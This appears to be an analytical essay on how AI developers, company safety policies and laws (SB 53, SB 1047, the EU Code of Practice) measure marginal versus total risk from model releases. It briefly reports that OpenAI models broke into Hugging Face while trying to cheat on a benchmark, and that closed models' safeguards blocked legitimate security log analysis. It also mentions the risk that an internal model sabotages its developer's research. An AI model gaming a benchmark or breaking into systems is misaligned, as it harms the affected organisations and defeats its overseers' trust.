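Defenders might also use the new model, for example to design vaccines or improve the screening of DNA orders. Attackers with the new model would cause 20,000 expected deaths over the six months, 5,000 more than without the release, so defenders would have to prevent a quarter of those deaths to offset the increase. That would be hard, because most defensive work takes longer than six months. A better vaccine would keep saving lives for decades, but if an equal model was coming anyway, defenders would have started the same work six months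 later. The benefit of the release is therefore only what defenders gain by starting earlier.

Credit for safety research needs the same correction. Greenblatt compares a world that has very capable open models with one that has none, so both the deaths and the research benefit are smaller for one release among several similar ones, though not necessarily by the same proportion. A slightly better model might help an attacker get past the hardest step, while researchers who study how models work can often use last year's model. Or a model with an unusual design might teach researchers a great deal while giving attackers nothing new.

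### The argument of July 2026

These questions became a public dispute in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese models. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that a week later a group of technology companies published an open letter that mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. The letter, on Microsoft's page *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

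Much of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control of their own technology. On safety, it concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues against prohibition. It argues that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability, and that more people can find and fix an open model's flaws. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

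Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a statement Anthropic published. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce misuse, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to plan attacks. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighter controls on chips and large-scale distillation.

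Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more. In biology, he feared, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting people against it would take years even if everything went well. In the worked example, attackers could then use the whole six-month lead and defenders hardly any of it. Amodei wanted tests to examine both his worry and the letter's claim.

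Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue from closed models. These interests don't fully explain which side each company took, because OpenAI and Google also signed the letter.

The response to that month's break-in at Hugging Face gave the supporters a fresh example of defensive use. OpenAI models carried out the break-in, and Axios reports that they were trying to cheat on a benchmark. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff trying to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events first sent the logs to leading closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours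 what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

This incident is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, but the benefit came from GLM-5.2, which was already public. It supports publishing the next, more capable model only if GLM-5.2 would have failed at the job. A closed developer could also have provided a substitute by giving verified security teams a model with fewer filters, although the credentials would then have left Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face itself says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. The incident also offers little guidance about a biological virus, because it concerns computer security, where a defender can respond within a weekend.

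The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard works for hacking, where incidents are frequent, but less well for pandemics. In the invented example, a successful attack happens once every 25 years on average, even with the new model. A government that waits for demonstrated harm could therefore see dozens of releases before a single attack kills a million people.

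Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), is more relaxed about waiting. He notes that most bioterrorists are incompetent and that the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects the first AI-assisted attack to be small, because AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects governments to ban open models in a panic soon afterwards. If he is right, the estimates above give too much weight to the worst outcomes.

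Alexander himself raises the main counterargument, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the small improvement and the large one. He thinks AI is more likely to make attempts both more frequent and deadlier, which would provide a warning, and that hacking will alarm governments first anyway. But a ban after the warning would stop only later releases, so a developer can rely on a government's reaction only if the models already public by then don't make a pandemic possible.

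## Company policies that compare a model with its competitors'

Until a government intervenes, AI companies decide for themselves how much risk a release may add. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which are voluntary rules for handling dangerous models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, refer to competitors' models, openly or by implication. Under such a framework, a company could weaken the safeguards on its own model because a rival has released an equally capable one with less protection.

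### How the clauses spread

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its own rules only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI would help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would have acted only in consultation with governments.

Anthropic added a broader clause in October 2024, and it was still in the policy in May 2025. Under this clause, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that the increase in risk attributable to it "would be small" in that situation. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge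 the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards when another developer's model reaches High or Critical, OpenAI's two highest risk levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

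OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's stops two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, which Anthropic's clause did not do. But the least careful developer still determines how far the others may lower their safeguards. If three companies rate 8, 8 and 3 on some scale of safeguards, OpenAI's rule lets the first two drop to 4. If a newcomer then releases an equally capable model that rates 1, they can drop to 2.

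Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but it may still accept weaker security for a model if public models with similar abilities have weaker security too. The security clause is one of the easier ones to defend, because a thief gains little by stealing a model's weights when equally capable weights are free to download.

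Meta's framework, also from February 2025, makes the comparison part of its risk thresholds, which depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Lawyers call this a but-for test because it depends on whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's action.

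Taken literally, Meta's test fails when there are two dangerous models. Suppose Meta and another company each publish a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If only one of the models existed, the novice would use that one and the attack would still occur. Neither model is therefore uniquely enabling, although there would be no attack if neither existed. The test also ignores changes in probability. A model could raise an attacker's chance of success from three in 100,000 to four in 100,000 without being essential to the attack.

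Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. They also note that Meta weighs benefits when deciding how to release a model below the critical threshold, which may lead it to accept weaker safeguards. Other companies that use Meta's models as their baseline could then weaken their own safeguards.

Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and "existing tools", which may or may not include rivals' AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed the companies' policies and found that they don't consistently state which baseline they use.

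### Anthropic drops its unilateral limit

Until 2026, Anthropic's clause on competitors was an exception to a firm commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". This commitment limited absolute risk and, apart from the exception, applied regardless of what other developers did.

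Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still the current version on 2 December.

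Anthropic promises that if a model can replace the rare specialists needed to design a new biological weapon, it will apply at least its existing ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that such a model won't make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely, even if well-funded attackers try to steal it.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it has to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each kind of threat, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small.

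Further duties apply if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. The report must then explain:

- how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its existing models or developing better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

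A Risk Report normally needs approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, must also approve it.

These rules require much more disclosure than the 2024 clause did, which makes it harder for Anthropic to use a marginal risk argument without saying so. But Anthropic itself judges whether the industry's risk is high and whether the argument played a major role. The policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", so a competitor's risk belongs in the baseline only if it would exist whatever Anthropic did. If Anthropic's progress spurs the competitor on, or Anthropic could have persuaded it to add safeguards,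 some of the risk was avoidable.

An appendix contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that reach its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it has one |
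| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' safety, and delay until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and careless | No specific commitment |

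Anthropic's own list doesn't include the last row, although that row describes the situation that led the company to change its policy. Since April, Anthropic has stated in the policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the list doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to pause. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the same research centre as Williams and colleagues, welcomes the Risk Reports but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep. That is reasonable, but a public promise also puts pressure on a company to keep it, and Anthropic has removed some of that pressure on itself.

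### The case against acting alone

Anthropic describes its reason as a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on all the leading developers, so if one pauses to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

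One argument against a company's restraint is that it may do little good, because users will turn to another model. Another is that it may do harm, because the industry would lose a good influence. A company can reject the first argument for its own products and still rely on the second.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company at the front of the field can make the total risk lower than it would be without that company, because other companies can adopt its published safety methods and have to match its practices to attract staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

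This is a consequential argument with a wide system boundary. The net harm from a company staying in the race is roughly the harm its own models add, plus the harm from speeding up its rivals, minus the harm it prevents by making those rivals more careful. If its models are easy to replace, they add little harm, and the total depends mostly on the other two terms, which nobody has measured. Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of recruitment, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

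The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report lists several ways this happens: competitors train their models on Claude's answers and use Claude in their own development, Anthropic's research spreads, and its commercial success attracts investment. Thezvi adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and thinks this has affected OpenAI in particular.

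### When a rival's weak safeguards leave the risk unchanged

A company that wants to use one of these clauses has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own safeguards would not add much risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do any of this reliably. A rival may exaggerate what its model can do and may keep its safeguards secret. Even with full access to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not tell whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger safeguards. Companies may also overrate their own safeguards and underrate a competitor's, especially when that would save them money.

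Even if a company assesses a rival's model correctly, releasing its own model can still add risk if bad actors don't know about the rival's model, can't easily switch to it, or gain something from using both.

Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack, but only 200 of them have heard of an obscure model that will provide it. A famous model of equal ability refuses. If its developer removes the safeguards because the help is "already available", the number of people who can get help rises from 200 to 1,000. The developer implicitly assumed that all 1,000 could already get it.

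Switching models is often easy, but not always. Anyone could download Kimi K3, for example, but few people had the hardware to run it. Someone who already pays for a closed model and uses it every day might never make the effort to switch.

Models can also complement each other. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one model can help with the first three and another with the last three. Misusers need both models to complete the attack, so if the second developer drops its safeguards because the first model is already unsafe, it makes the whole attack possible.

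The argument hardly works for accidents, since a rival's equally bad chatbot doesn't protect people who get dangerous medical advice from this one. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the standard gets stricter as the state of the art improves. By contrast, the AI companies' clauses become more lenient when a competitor does worse. Both standards use a moving baseline, so the problem with the AI clauses comes partly from which competitor they let a company choose for comparison.

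### Small steps

Williams and colleagues describe two ways that comparisons with competitors could erode safety standards. One careless company might prompt the rest to lower their safeguards quickly, or small increases in risk might accumulate without anyone noticing.

A limit on marginal risk is also easy to get around if it applies to each release separately. Suppose a company may add at most one unit of risk to what is already available, and it has a model that would add five. It can publish four intermediate versions first, so that each of the five releases adds one unit and passes the test, but the total rises by five. Measuring every release against the same fixed baseline would show the full increase.

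This can happen without any company intending it, because developers already release models in small steps for commercial reasons, and several do so at once. If ten companies each raise the total risk by one percentage point a month, the total rises by ten points a month, but each company can truthfully report a one-point increase.

One remedy is a single limit, shared by all developers, on how fast total risk may rise. Amodei's essay proposes legislation with a similar aim, including speed limits to prevent runaway AI self-improvement. Those speed limits would apply to capabilities, but a developer can also make a model more dangerous by removing a safeguard.

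*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation is the most demanding, because a company that has always compared its models with the newest alternatives may not have tracked total risk.

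### Three developers and one catastrophe

Suppose three companies offer interchangeable models, any one of which is enough for people to commit 90 frauds a year. If one company withdraws its model, people still commit 90 frauds a year with the other two, so each model adds no frauds given the other two. Yet if all three companies withdrew their models, there would be no frauds.

The same thing happens in a milder form when the developers may fail. Suppose that each of three developers independently has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed has a 10% chance of having made its AI safe, in which case that AI prevents any later one from doing harm. The chance of catastrophe is then 90% of the chance that at least one developer succeeds. With three developers this is

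0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) = 89.28%

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points. An equal share of the total would be about 29.8 points, ten times as much. Any of the three could be counted as the third, so each can correctly say that its own withdrawal would lower the risk by less than three points.

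Some critics of marginal risk argue that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from each should be three to ten times smaller than the total, which would still be far too high. In this example, the marginal risk is 31 times smaller than the total, because one developer's success makes the others' nearly irrelevant. The critics' estimate is more accurate when the risks are small and independent. If each of three developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97%, and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points, close to an equal share of 0.99.

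Real developers use similar methods, so their risks are not independent. In the extreme case, all three models share the same flaws, so either all of them fail or none do. The total risk is then only 1%, but the third developer adds nothing to it. Similar technology makes each company's marginal argument more convincing, even when their combined risk is serious.

The figure of 2.88 points also assumes that the other two developers carry on as before. Suppose one company's withdrawal had a 10% chance of persuading both of the others to stop. Withdrawal would then lower the risk by an expected 0.1 × 89.28 + 0.9 × 2.88 = 11.52 points, four times the original figure. A 10% chance may be optimistic, but leaving it out of the calculation means assuming it is zero.

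Whether such persuasion could work depends partly on the size of the risk. If a project had a 72% chance of killing everyone, even a selfish developer would stop if it trusted the others to stop, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. If the risk is smaller and the profit is large, developers may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if everyone stopped.

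Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors would help in a stag hunt, where the main obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. It would help much less in a prisoner's dilemma, because competitors would gain by being careless whatever Anthropic promised. The companies would then need an enforceable agreement or a regulator.

### Dividing the harm into shares

The Shapley value can also divide risk among competitors, by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could have arrived. In the example, each developer comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third, so its share is

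(72 + 14.4 + 2.88) / 3 = 29.76 points

This matches the equal share because the developers are identical. The method is more useful when they differ. Suppose people could commit 90 frauds a year with a careless company's model, but only 30 with either of two careful companies' models. The models are otherwise interchangeable, so the total with all three available is 90. All three models make the first 30 frauds possible, so each company's share of those is 10. Only the careless company's model makes the other 60 possible, so that company's total share is 70.

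Now one of the careful companies weakens its safeguards to match the careless one.

| | Share before the change | Share after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Careless company | 70 | 40 |
| Company that weakens its safeguards | 10 | 40 |
| Company that remains careful | 10 | 10 |
| **Total frauds** | 90 | 90 |

A test of marginal risk shows no change, because the total is still 90. The Shapley value shows that the company has taken on much more of the responsibility, and would be a sensible basis for dividing the cost of a compensation fund, for example. But it has the awkward side effect of lowering the original careless company's share by 30, although that company has done nothing to improve.

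A company can't use the Shapley value to decide whether to release a model. If the company restored its safeguards to eliminate its extra 30 frauds, people would still commit all 90 with the careless model. The shares also depend on who else is in the market. If three identical companies cause 90 frauds together, each has a share of 30. If a fourth enters, each share falls to 22.5, though no product has become safer.

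### Harm that several acts cause together

It may be wrong for a company to release a model even if the release makes no difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in which two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter made the victim's death more certain, given what the other did. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

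Parfit defined the group responsible for a harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently, so that bystanders aren't blamed. If three models are interchangeable, that group is all three developers. It doesn't include a fourth developer whose model is too weak to help with the fraud, even if that model was on sale at the same time.

Parfit applied the same reasoning to very small contributions in another case, where each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause agony. If making an unnoticeable difference were a sufficient defence, all of the torturers could use it.

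His principle doesn't settle the argument with Anthropic, because it allows for acts that also do good. Someone who joins a dangerous group to restrain it may be acting well. Anthropic's defence then depends on whether it restrains its competitors, and it isn't enough that others would build the models anyway.

Some courts have moved in the same direction in cases that resemble the example of the five asbestos mines, in which each company can truthfully say that its own negligence made no difference. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, considered workers with mesothelioma who had been exposed to asbestos in several jobs. Scientists could not identify which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so no worker could satisfy the but-for test against any employer. The court instead accepted proof that an employer had materially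 increased the risk.

In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the court limited what each employer had to pay to a share proportional to the risk it had created, similar to the split the Shapley value might give. Within months, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma and made each responsible employer liable to the victim for the full amount, so that victims would not lose money when a former employer had gone bankrupt.

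These cases are an imperfect guide to AI. In the employers' cases nobody could identify the cause, whereas investigators may be able to prove which model a criminal used. The dispute would then be whether another model would have helped the criminal as much. Courts have also relaxed the but-for test only in special circumstances. Still, Williams and colleagues warn that a company that recognises a danger, adds safeguards and later removes them because of a competitor will find it hard to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

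### Limits on total risk

Companies could instead agree on how much total risk is acceptable. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung call this kind of limit a risk threshold, which states how likely a given amount of harm is allowed to be. Most companies use capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known weapon. The three consider risk thresholds more principled but much harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate judges of how much risk is acceptable.

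Even a risk threshold may need a baseline. One illustrative threshold limits how much an AI system may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. If the increase is measured from the best models available at the time, small increases can accumulate from one release to the next. Only a limit on total risk, or on the increase since a fixed date, prevents this.

How a limit on total risk applies to each developer depends on how their risks combine. Suppose society will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. If the danger is misuse and the models are interchangeable, attackers will choose the least protected one, so the total stays near 1% as long as each model would meet the limit if it were the only one available. If the danger is independent accidents, three developers at 1% each would bring the total to nearly 3%, so each has to stay at about a third of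 a percent. If attackers can combine models, the total may exceed the limit even if every model meets it alone.

For interchangeable models, this approach has a clear advantage over marginal risk. Suppose one company's model creates a 3% risk of misuse and two others would create 0.5% each. The first company would have to change to meet the limit. A marginal test would instead let the other two weaken their safeguards until their models were as risky as the first, and then no model would add to the risk already created by the other two.

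One developer can't enforce the limit on another. If a competitor has already used up the whole allowance, a careful company can stay below its own limit without bringing the total down. This is why Anthropic now treats its strictest standards as recommendations for the industry. It wants third parties to decide which developers must prove that their systems are safe and whether the proof is good enough, and it wants standards to be similar across countries.

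A company could still accept an absolute limit on its own models while it waits for such a system, as Anthropic did until 2026. It would lose some business, and perhaps some influence, to less careful rivals. But the risk from its own models would stay below a fixed level, however careless its competitors became. OpenAI's clause doesn't guarantee this, because it lets the company's safeguards fall almost as far as a competitor's.

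### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report under the new policy, published in August 2026, considers both absolute and marginal risk, according to thezvi. Its main ratings are for absolute risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developer would object to. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated AI research as low, and the risk from biological weapons as low but not negligible.

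The report covers Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic did not plan to release and that was somewhat more capable than its best public model at the time. Comparing such a system with products on the market wouldn't help much in assessing the danger that it sabotages its own developer's research, because a rival's model can't take its place inside Anthropic. Absolute risk is the more useful measure for this threat.

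Ratings such as "low" are hard to use for marginal risk because they can't be subtracted from one another. Anthropic gives some numbers for new biological weapons. In thezvi's account, it puts the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20%. Multiplying these gives between 0.0005% and 0.2% per group. For ten groups, those figures imply the overall range that thezvi reports, from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade.

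The upper end of the range is 400 times the lower end, and the blogger thezvi considers several of the inputs too low. He also points out that an attempt's chance of success depends on how much AI helps. To estimate what Claude adds, an analyst would need to know a group's chance of success with Claude, with only competitors' models, and with no AI.

The report also argues that Anthropic's presence at the front of the field does more good than harm. It cites the company's safeguards, its openness about risks, its support for some safety laws and its decision to give Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first. Anthropic concludes that continuing to develop AI passes a cost-benefit test. The blogger thinks that several of these benefits are real but that the company can't judge the matter objectively.

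*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's external assessment of that section, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but the reviewers say that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also order an external review, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for this report.

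## Laws that exempt what is already available

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in 2026, but laws are harder to change. They contain the same choices about baselines and system boundaries, usually in a definition or an exemption, where a few words can determine whether a developer has to count a danger.

### California: a baseline without AI models

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to publish a report on each new model. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments, but the law sets no limit on the risk itself.

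*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

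The definition excludes information that people can already get, in substantially similar form, from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The term covers Kimi K3, gpt-oss and nearly every chatbot, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model already gives it. The baseline is therefore websites, books and papers, much like what the internet-only control group could use in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4.

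The California State Assembly lists this exemption among the amendments to the bill. The exemption covers only information, so it doesn't help a developer whose model attacks a network by itself. It also may not help a developer whose model combines facts from 50 papers into clear instructions, since none of the papers contains those instructions in a similar form.

The baseline of already available information can still change. If somebody posts a model's answer on an ordinary web page, that page is arguably a source other than a foundation model. The law has no rule for such cases. A specialised AI tool for designing proteins may also count as a source other than a foundation model, because it isn't general-purpose.

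Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If a criminal uses a chatbot to translate a ransom note and a separate program to break into a hospital's computers, the chatbot's developer can probably exclude the harm from the break-in.

Under SB 53, a model can materially contribute to an attack even if another model would have done just as well, so the law avoids the flaw in Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The law applies consequential accounting to books and websites, because it subtracts what they would have provided anyway. Its treatment of rival models is closer to attributional accounting, because it considers the contribution of the model that the attacker used.

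SB 53 also defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify. A developer that publishes weights should therefore count foreseeable harm from modified versions, although the law doesn't state this directly. The harm must come from a single incident, so thousands of separate frauds don't count, however large their combined losses.

### What the vetoed bill would have done

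California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that year. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than the models it covered. The LessWrong post *My takes on SB 1047* points out that developers could still have been liable for public information that an ordinary person couldn't find. SB 53 doesn't require that an ordinary person be able to find the information, so an article in a specialist journal may now be enough to exclude it.

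SB 53 treats other AI models more strictly than SB 1047 did, by leaving all foundation models out of the baseline of what is already available. SB 1047 mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, so a cheaper open model counted as an ordinary source. If that model gave the public a dangerous answer, every later model could have given the same answer without adding to the harm the bill counted.

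SB 1047 was more explicit about modified versions. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. Below that line, the original developer would generally have remained responsible for taking reasonable care. The clause is awkwardly drafted and could be read to leave out fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million, but the bill required the developer's testing to cover all later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. It also required the developer to take reasonable care to make any critical harm traceable to the model or modified version that caused it, which would have directly helped with attribution.

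### The European Union: weaker models and safe models

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", can help show that they comply by following the safety and security rules in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A developer that signs the code may release a model only after judging its systemic risks acceptable, so the main standard is absolute risk. But two provisions compare one model with another.

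The first is about theft. Signatories must protect a model's weights unless its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is the same as in Google DeepMind's security clause, but a model that only matches the downloadable one isn't exempt. This leaves some room for measurement error.

The exemption doesn't require the downloadable model to be safe or to have been assessed. One careless release anywhere in the world can therefore remove the duty to protect every weaker model. The damage is limited here because the exemption covers only security against theft and unauthorised access, but the same wording would be dangerous in a rule about safeguards against misuse.

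For safety, the code instead compares a model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer must also know the reference model in detail. The code assumes that developers know their own models this well, but having the weights of a rival's model isn't enough.

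A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm
- its scores on relevant tests are no higher, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk
- no known difference, for example in safeguards, would materially raise the risk

An open-weight model would probably fail the last condition if the reference model were closed, because outsiders can remove its safeguards.

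A developer that meets the conditions doesn't have to arrange tests by independent evaluators or give outside researchers free access for later study. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that it need not publish summaries of its safety documents. It still has to do its own assessment of the model. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. This suggests that a model released under this exemption can't serve as the reference for the next one, which would prevent a long series of small increases in risk.

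According to Williams and colleagues, the code appears to permit comparisons with open models for security, but it is less clear whether it does for safety. The conditions for a reference model make it hard for a company to argue that a careless rival has made the company's safeguards pointless.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also has a moving baseline, because the risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced" models. As those models improve, an older model could fall outside the definition while remaining just as dangerous. A separate rule limits this problem. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have such capabilities, and this threshold doesn't rise automatically.

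### A third of the original computing power

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, the party legally responsible for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

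For a large model, a third is a great deal. A common approximation for training is

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where tokens are the short pieces of text that a model learns from. An invented model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The table prices computing at one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, the ratio between SB 1047's two thresholds for new models.

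| Modification | Operations | Rough cost | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 3 × 10²⁰ | $300 | One millionth |
| An attacker with a million dollars for computing | 10²⁴ | $1 million | 0.3% |
| SB 1047's computing threshold for a new developer | 3 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | 10% |
| The Commission's threshold | 10²⁶ | $100 million | 33% |

The $300 modification would have to be more than 300,000 times larger to reach the Commission's threshold. Yet 100 million tokens is far more text than anyone needs to remove a model's refusals. Even an attacker with a million dollars, the minimum budget OpenAI assumed in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, would use only a hundredth of the computing power needed to reach the threshold.

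The European Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat modifiers of large and small models equally, since training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more computing power. It admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as forward-looking. Computing power is easy to measure in advance but is a poor indicator of danger, because retraining a model to answer questions about pathogens may take no more of it than retraining the model to write poetry.

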